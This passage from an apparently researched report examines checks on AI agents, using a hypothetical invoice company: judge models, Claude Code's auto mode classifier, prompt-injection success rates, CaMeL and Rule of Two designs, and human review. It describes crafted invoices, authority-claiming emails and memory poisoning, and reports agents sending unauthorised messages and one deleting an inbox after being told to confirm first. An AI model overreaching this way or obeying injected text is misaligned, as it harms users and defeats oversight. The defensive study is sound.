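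The judges in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Advani's claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same reviewing effort also needs discounting, because nearly half the cases in the judges' test set were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its set would have found little more than a fifth of the false successes. The classifier's score also fell to about 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail conversations, and recovering most of the loss took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind.

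### Why a judge may repeat the agent's mistake

A judge model may be wrong in the same cases as the agent, which are the cases where it is most needed. Răduță and colleagues argue that a judge is prone to the same preference for plausible text that produced the agent's error. Qiu and colleagues found that models that hallucinate less when writing are also better at locating false statements in a text, which suggests that both abilities draw on the same knowledge. If so, a model that lacks a fact will tend both to make up a false one when writing and to accept a false one when checking another model's text.

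Models from one family usually share much of their training data and many of their training methods, so they are likely to have similar gaps in what they have learned. A judge from another developer should have different gaps, but the company can find out how different only by running both models on the same invoices. Artificial Analysis grades its legal benchmark with a panel of three judges from three developers, and reports minimal self-preference in the panel. However, a judge that doesn't favour its own output can still misread a smudged figure the same way the agent did.

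Using a judge from a different model family does not correct errors in the information it shares with the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points to earlier findings that a verifier adds little when it has the same information as the agent it checks. If the text extracted from a scan is wrong, every model that reads it will be misled. The invoice company can give the judge the original image instead. It can also have the judge read the total without seeing the agent's answer and have a program compare the two, which avoids asking the judge a leading question about whether 1,340.00 looks right.

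### Checking an action before it runs

Fixed permission rules can stop a command before it runs, but they often cannot express the condition that matters. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules that developers had written in plain language for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. By an automated count, 16.6% of the rules had a matching control, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns do not inspect.

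Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model for such cases. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, an action can take one of three routes:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because version control makes them easy to review.
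- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

The classifier starts with a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. Under the classifier's instructions, even an action that would help with the task needs the user's authorisation. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations and the tools' replies. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. It also means the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

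The system tells a blocked agent why it was blocked, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually causes just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed.

Anthropic published these rates for the two stages in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
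|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the code's history. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

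Later tests gave quite different numbers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in a study, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that deliberately made it unclear what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Even among the overreaching actions that the classifier was meant to check, the miss rate was 70%.

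That last result is second-hand and covers only 253 actions, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own account of where the classifier fails. A miss rate depends on the cases as well as the check, so a company that gives its agent vague instructions should expect a rate higher than 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Checking what actually changed

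After an agent acts, a program can compare the state of the system with what the agent was supposed to do. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project that trains agents to use computers, does this for tasks that alter a database. A program lists every row that changed during the task, and a language model then judges whether the task made the intended change and no others. Because the program finds the changes, the model only has to interpret them. If the invoice agent corrects a supplier's address and also alters the payment terms, the list will show both changes.

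Such a check uses evidence that agents tend to overlook. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Advani's results also support checking outcomes independently. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could verify the result. Telecom was the only setting with this kind of verification, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

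The check takes little effort when the system keeps good records, but it runs only after the action has taken place. For payments, the company should run it on the request before the payment service releases the money.

### Setting the threshold

Most probabilistic checks produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases and raises more false alarms. Advani's results for the word-frequency classifier show the exchange. Per 1,000 conversations that ended in a real or a false success, about 70 were false successes, and the classifier's published rates work out as follows:

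| Conversations flagged | False successes caught | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 8 |

The first 50 flags find 36 false successes, the next 50 find 14, and the next 100 find only 12. The company should judge a lower threshold by what the extra flags find, since the average over all flags makes them look better than they are. An extra flag is worth its cost if:

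chance that the case is bad × loss that a review would prevent > cost of the review

About one flag in eight in the last batch is correct, so reviewing that batch is worthwhile only if missing a false success is worse than doing about eight reviews. By the same rule, the threshold for review depends on the action. For example, a change of bank details warrants review at a much lower level of suspicion than a small payment does.

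The rule needs real probabilities, but a model's score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of error. To find out what the scores mean, the company can run the check on several hundred past invoices that staff have already labelled good or bad, then calculate the share that were bad in each range of scores. It should repeat this whenever it changes the model or takes on many new suppliers.

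For a panel of judges, the threshold is how many must object. *YouRA* (2026) used four models from different developers to look for hallucinations in AI-written research papers, and it reports both the cases that any judge flagged and those that all four flagged. Flagging on any objection minimises misses, while requiring all four to agree minimises false alarms. Auto mode manages this trade-off in two stages, with a cautious filter for every action and a slower second check of whatever the filter flags.

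### The invoice company's first check

Suppose the company combines format rules, arithmetic, comparison with orders and source matching into one check. It catches 90% of the 200 ordinary errors and 2 of the 10 crafted invoices, and it raises a false alarm on 2% of the 9,790 good invoices. In a month it produces these results:

| | Received | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 200 | 180 | 20 |
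| Crafted invoices | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Good invoices | 9,790 | 196 | 9,594 |
| Total | 10,000 | 378 | 9,622 |

Of the 378 flagged invoices, 182 (48%) are bad, compared with 2.1% of all invoices received, so reviewers will find bad invoices far more often by checking the flagged ones than by sampling at random. Reviewers can examine 500 cases carefully, which is enough to cover every flagged invoice and 122 others.

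That margin depends mostly on the false alarm rate, because there are so many good invoices. If that rate were about 3.2%, the flags would fill the reviewers' capacity. At 8.5%, the rate of auto mode's fast filter, false alarms alone would total 832. If a better agent made only 100 errors a month, the same check would flag about 290 invoices, and only 32% of them would be bad. The check would work as well as before, but reviewers would find fewer errors in each batch, which can make it harder for them to stay attentive.

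The check lets 28 bad invoices through, about 0.3% of all the invoices it passes. Eight of those 28 are crafted invoices, compared with 10 of the 210 bad invoices before the check.

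## Inputs crafted to pass automated checks

The invoice company's first check misses 10% of ordinary errors but 80% of crafted invoices, because an attacker can design an invoice to pass the check. The attacker can make the figures add up, use a real order number, and choose the kind of document the check handles worst. A check that misses 1% of ordinary cases may miss nearly every case of one rare type, and an attacker needs only that type and can send invoices repeatedly.

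### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

A filter that stopped 95% of crafted invoices would let through one in 20. An attacker who sent 14 would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who sent 60 would have a 95% chance. Invoices cost almost nothing to send. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security.

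For Claude Opus 4.7's single-attempt success rate of roughly 0.1%, the formula gives 9.5% over 100 attempts, while Anthropic reported 5–6%. Rounding alone could explain the difference, since "roughly 0.1%" covers anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives a range of 4.9% to 13.9% over 100 attempts.

Even with exact figures, the formula can be wrong, because it assumes that attempts are independent and real attempts are not. Successes tend to cluster in a few weak spots, so the measured rate is lower than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests that the security firm Gray Swan ran on Claude Sonnet 5, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. About 0.3% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about 18 scenarios, but it broke only seven.

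Attackers can succeed more often if they learn from failure. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant with ready-made emails, which got it to send an unauthorised message 0.67% of the time. They then had a language model write the emails and revise them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, using three runs of up to 15 emails each. At the ready-made emails' rate, 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once only 26% of the time. Revision explains only part of the difference, because the attacking model also knew the assistant's standing instructions and its first email already worked 61% of the time.

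The table compares the formula with published results for Claude models. The older figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, except those for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, which come from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking of the models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
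|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

For the two oldest models, the shortfall suggests that the attacker failed in some scenarios whatever it tried. For Fable 5.1, the shortfall comes mostly from rounding. Five of 7,124 runs succeeded, or 0.07%, and that rate gives the 1.0% that Anthropic measured.

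The formula also assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that the company notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds becomes:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failed attempt has an even chance of being detected and getting the attacker shut out, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 9.5%, however many times they try. An invoice that the filter stops is therefore worth investigating, even though it did no harm. Because an attacker who is shut out can return with a new email address for free, the company would do better to suspend automatic payment for every invoice that resembles the one it caught.

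### Newer models and stronger attackers

Published attack success rates have fallen a long way, but each one measures a model against a particular set of attacks. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic released Opus 5, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The September card lists a rate of 4.8% for the same model, after an update to the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also started counting answers from the older model that takes over when a safety classifier blocks a request, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

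Gray Swan has since trained a stronger automated attacker on the 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 57% of its attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. Anthropic then switched on probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and the rates dropped to 13% and 18%. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

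Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers seldom get to train on the system they are attacking. All the successful attacks counted in Fable 5.1's result came through the older fallback model, Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that tests only the model named in its contract would miss this weakness in the fallback. In a browser test of 110 scenarios, with attacks prepared in advance and auto mode's safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1.

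*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, tests later models on long office tasks. Attack success rates at five attempts are 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The choice of model evidently affects security, but even the lowest rate is too high for an agent that can move money unsupervised.

A result of zero successful attacks needs the same caution. An outside firm made 720 attempts to inject instructions into Claude Code in auto mode, and none worked. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that soon afterwards a targeted attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time, on a small sample. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), adaptive attacks similarly defeated most of the published defences tested. *GPT-Red*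 (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, and that it trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests no longer could.

### Why filters miss persuasive text

Early prompt injections were often blunt commands planted in a web page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It cites an email written to look like routine office correspondence, which worked on ChatGPT half the time in a 2025 test. Filters for malicious text usually miss such messages, because catching them is similar to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

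Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured the problem with 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed authority the user had not given. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers received only the email, which made the test nearly impossible by design, but a filter in front of an agent often receives nothing more.

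Training a model to resist injection did not solve this either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, with SecAlign, a version trained against injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model wrongly sent a reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign to 88%. In a separate test with 4,300 injections written by people, neither model obeyed any, but SecAlign reported only 55% of them to the user, against 90% for the original. Training a model to ignore suspicious text can apparently also make it less likely to report that text. Both models are well behind current ones, so the exact percentages are less useful than the finding that models should be tested for both wrongly obeying injections and failing to report them.

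An attacker hiding instructions in an invoice would naturally write them in the language of finance. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) studied injections written in the vocabulary of the field they target. Across three model families, having a model paraphrase each document before the agent read it worked better than Llama Guard 4, a commercial-style safety classifier. In finance, however, some attacks got through every defence of this kind, and a defence that halved the attack success rate on one model could have no effect on another.

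OpenAI treats the agent as a company treats a customer service clerk who can issue refunds. The company expects some customers to get refunds by lying, so it caps the amount the clerk can refund. In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the agent, and a *sink*, which is an ability of the agent that the attacker can use to cause harm. The designs below break the connection between the two, so they work even if nobody recognises the attack.

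### Fixing the plan before reading the document

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models to separate instructions from data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes them as a planner that decides what to do without ever seeing what the tools return, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted material but makes no decisions.

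In the invoice agent, the planner would receive only the company's instructions. From these it would write a short program that extracts the supplier number, amount and order number from the document, fetches the order, compares the amounts, and requests payment if they match. The quarantined model would then read the invoice and fill in the three values. Instructions in the invoice to email a price list would have no effect, because the program has no step for sending email. The invoice could still supply a false amount. To guard against false values, the harness can record where each value came from, so that a fixed rule can, for example, block payment to an account number that appears only in the invoice.

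With this protection, the planner has to write code that handles a tool's reply before seeing one, so somebody must document the format of every reply in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job. The protection also requires more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applied the design to agents that operate a computer screen, input grew by about two-thirds and the text the models generated grew about 35-fold.

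The main drawback of a defence can be that the agent completes fewer tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that on a set of newly generated attacks, CaMeL cut the success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence tested, but the agent scored only 27.5% for completing its tasks. Another defence let through 7.5% of attacks and scored 90%. The percentages fit a test of about 40 cases, in which 2.5% would be a single successful attack, so the difference in security between the two defences could be chance, but the difference in task completion is far too large to be.

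Some tasks do not fit the design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives the example of an assistant that should read an email and, if the email proposes a meeting, add it to a calendar. The untrusted text has to drive the action. The usual remedy is to ask the user to approve the action, which brings back approval fatigue and lets the attacker try to deceive the user. The study also notes that CaMeL does not stop a document from producing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways of leaking information past it.

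The design suits paying invoices better than managing an inbox, because the steps in paying an invoice are nearly always the same. The company would lose the agent's help with unusual invoices, such as one sent with a covering note that half the chairs arrived broken.

Anthropic describes a looser version, in which a sub-agent reads the untrusted material and returns structured facts to the main agent instead of the raw text. But the main agent may trust those facts more than it would trust the document, because they came from another agent. An instruction can still get through in a free-text field such as "comments", though not in a field that accepts only a number.

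### Denying one agent the full combination

A simpler approach is to consider only what the agent can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

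- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes payments and deletions as well as leaks. Meta's version is therefore more useful for the invoice company, whose main worry is a wrong payment.

Each way of satisfying the rule has a drawback. An email assistant that reads only messages from trusted senders ignores everyone else. One with no access to private data cannot answer questions about the user's affairs. One that writes only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, needs the user's time. Willison, in a note collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, thinks outside communication is by far the easiest to restrict without ruining the product. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting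 outbound requests. OpenAI's security chief has acknowledged that the mode removes some functionality and recommends it only for people at elevated risk.

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person, or "another reliable means of validation", supervises it. The invoice agent needs this exception because it reads documents from strangers, looks up orders and prices, and requests payments. Human approval of all 10,000 is impractical, but the payment service sends money only to approved suppliers, at the account on file, and that rule could reasonably serve as the other means of validation. The rule covers only payments, so the agent's emails need a separate limit, which the fixed templates provide.

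The company could also split the agent in two. One half would read invoices and return the three values, with no tools and no access to other records. The other half would have the tools but never receive a document. This would reduce flexibility about as much as CaMeL does, for much the same reason.

Meta says the rule does not address excessive privileges, hallucinations or other mistakes by the agent. An agent that fully complies with it could still misread a total.

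### The case that agents will always be open to injection

Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue why this is so, and reject the usual definition of injection as instructions hidden in data. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say the head of department has approved it. The text contains nothing suspicious, and whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real.

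The argument compares two situations. In one, the emailed approval is genuine and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker has produced the same email, and nothing the agent can verify contradicts it. Since the agent has identical information in both, it must pay with the same probability, *a*. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *a* and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − *a*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A stricter policy lowers the first rate but raises the second by the same amount. A more capable model does no better, because the text doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell the two situations apart.

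The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show that one always does. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can check. If the head of department records approvals in a system that the agent can query, the agent can tell the two situations apart and the dilemma disappears. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each means of verification covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new claims without limit.

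That reply is persuasive for a general assistant that handles whatever arrives in an inbox, but weaker for the invoice agent. The agent's few consequential actions depend on who the supplier is, what the company ordered and where the money goes, and the company can verify all three without relying on the invoice. OpenAI may well be right to expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but even a very perceptive clerk has to phone the supplier to learn whether a change of bank details is real.

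The argument also counts against designs that cut an agent off from outside content. An agent that can never act on an emailed approval will ignore genuine approvals too. A company has to decide which claims to verify automatically, which to refuse and which to send to someone who can check them.

### Signals that should send a case to a person

Human review helps most when an agent proposes a consequential action based on a claim that no system can verify. Four signals identify most of these cases without anyone having to recognise an attack.

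*Untrusted origin* means that a value or request came from text that an outsider could have written. The harness can label each piece of text by the tool that supplied it, without consulting the model. At the invoice company, this signal is present in all 10,000 cases, so it can't distinguish between them and should count only alongside one of the other signals. A trusted origin doesn't guarantee safety either, as Anthropic found when a colleague's email persuaded an employee to run a harmful prompt.

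*A changed payee* means that the name or account in a request differs in any way from the one on file. A program can check this by exact comparison. The comparison needs to use the record as it stood before the agent began work on the invoice, so that the agent can't remove the difference by updating the file first.

*A new destination* is an address, website or account that the company has never sent anything to. ChatGPT has a control of this kind, called Safe Url, which detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Users need to see the content because a website's name alone gives them little basis for a decision.

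*A request unrelated to the task* is the hardest to define. For a routine job, the company can list the tool calls needed and escalate anything else, such as an attempt to read a second supplier's prices while processing the first one's invoice. For open-ended work, a model has to judge relevance, and models tend to treat permission for one action as permission for another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models emails that combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, zero and zero. Adding that instruction takes little effort, and a harness that holds every outside message would enforce the rule even for GPT-5.2, which still sometimes broke it.

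The reviewer should receive the case with the signal that triggered the escalation, the origin of each disputed value and a source of evidence that the sender does not control, such as the phone number already on file. A reviewer who sees only the crafted invoice has the same information that misled the agent and may be misled too. Reviewers' time limits how many cases the company can escalate, so it may have to escalate some signals only when larger sums are involved.

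A crafted invoice can also avoid all the signals except origin. For example, an approved supplier could bill for goods that never arrived, using its usual account and the amount on the order. The payee and destination would be the same as before, and nothing about the request would be unusual. Only checking the invoice against the warehouse's record of goods received would expose the fraud.

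## Human review of agent actions

Escalating a case helps only if the person who receives it recognises a bad action and stops it. Reviewers caught every bad case in one published test and about one in seven in another. Expertise explains some of that difference, but much of it probably comes from what the reviewers were shown, which a company can change.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. By August 2026, it put the rate at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex.

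The approval rate alone cannot show whether users are reviewing an agent's requests carefully. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so an attentive user should approve most of it. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a company needs the approval rate for bad requests, and ordinary usage data does not identify which requests were bad.

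Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests, although people may reject a plan for reasons of taste as well as safety. In addition, 62% of users had opted out of at least some reviews, either by using the mode that skips prompts or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, which works only if the user notices the problem.

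Anthropic then measured attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and developers might be more careful with theirs. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default.

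In the same study, these testers would have added little as a second layer. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding them to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier allowed evidently tended to look acceptable to people too.

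### Approving actions one at a time

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving permission and preregistered the main analyses. In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

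One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| Method | Overreach approved when the person was asked | All overreach that went ahead |
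|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | 96 of 238 (40%) | 40% |
| Automatic review | 142 of 308 (46%) | 46% |
| User-written rules | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked no required action, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Their 67% approval rate is not strictly comparable with the other approval rates, because they saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them. After correction for multiple comparisons, user-written rules differed reliably only from step-by-step approval in how much overreach was blocked. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

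The 40% includes approvals that may not be mistakes, since a user is entitled to accept help that goes beyond the original request. In the step-by-step group, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post saying that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group's approval rate for overreach was 32%. Some approvals are harder to defend, because people who had set rules approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

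Approval fatigue can't explain much of this, because the step-by-step group made only 18 decisions, in less than two and a half minutes on average. The automatic review group received ten prompts, seven of them for overreach, but approved nearly half of the overreach. Fewer prompts evidently do not make people strict. But the day was simulated, and people might be more careful with their own money and messages.

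### Checking finished work

People who review an agent's finished work usually have more time than people who approve single actions, but they still miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps, called a trace.

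In the first study, employees of a large technology company worked with the agent and could correct it. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer.

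In the second study, people judged the agent's completed answers using one of three summaries. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A tidy account of the process can worsen this bias by persuading the reader without showing which step failed.

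The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than people using the old interface. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found the same combination of missed errors and high confidence. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did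 not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the supplied checks, but in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. For instance, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds, and only a test that included a refund could expose it. Similarly, adding up an invoice's line items again doesn't show a reviewer whether the goods arrived.

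The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but the longer time includes the repair.

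### A test in which reviewers caught everything

*VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. Its agent learns by writing lessons from past tasks into a memory, which experts check before deployment. To test the process, the researchers gave the agent 60 hostile instructions, each meant to leave a harmful rule in memory. Two automated stages stopped 47 of them, and human reviewers removed the 13 harmful rules that got through, including one never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

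Thirteen cases is a small sample. A reviewer who misses one bad entry in five would still catch 13 in a row about 5% of the time. But even that miss rate would be far better than the other studies' results, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad cases | Time per case | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | Paid testers | 1,053 | Not reported | 14% |
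| Yan, step-by-step approval | People without software backgrounds | 238 | About 8 seconds | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Technology company employees | About 70 | 5–9 minutes | 39–65%, depending on the summary |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Python programmers, mostly intermediate | 71 | About 8 minutes | 39% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Experts | 13 | About 8 seconds, in a separate test | 100% |

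Expertise probably helped the memory reviewers, as it did the programmers, but time probably did not. In a separate internal study, experienced annotators took about 8.4 seconds per memory entry with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases, compared with 72 seconds without it. That is about as long as Yan's participants spent on each action, and a small fraction of what the programmers spent. The memory reviewers had the advantage of only having to check, while the programmers also had to produce working code.

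The biggest difference is probably what the reviewers examined. A memory entry is a sentence that states a rule, and most people who read a rule against asking permission can see what is wrong with it. A silent defect is visible only to someone who works out what the code should have done. None of these studies varied expertise, time and the material reviewed separately, so this ranking of the causes is a judgement. It suggests that the invoice company should give reviewers short statements they can assess directly, such as "All future payments to this supplier will go to a new account", which is much closer to a memory entry than to a page of code.

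### Triggering the review

The harness, not the model, should control when an agent pauses for human review. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends defining the review triggers in code and enforcing them outside the model, even in the middle of a tool call. If the model controls when review happens, an ambiguous instruction or a crafted input can cause it to skip the review.

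Microsoft gives no measurements to support this design advice, but other sources provide evidence for it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. In the email test described earlier, GPT-5.2 also sometimes ignored an instruction to get approval first. At the invoice company, the payment service should hold any request with a changed payee until an approval arrives, regardless of what the agent has written about it.

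### Showing the effect and the origin

A reviewer may see nothing wrong with a bad request if the prompt describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice company's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

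The researchers tested four kinds of approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

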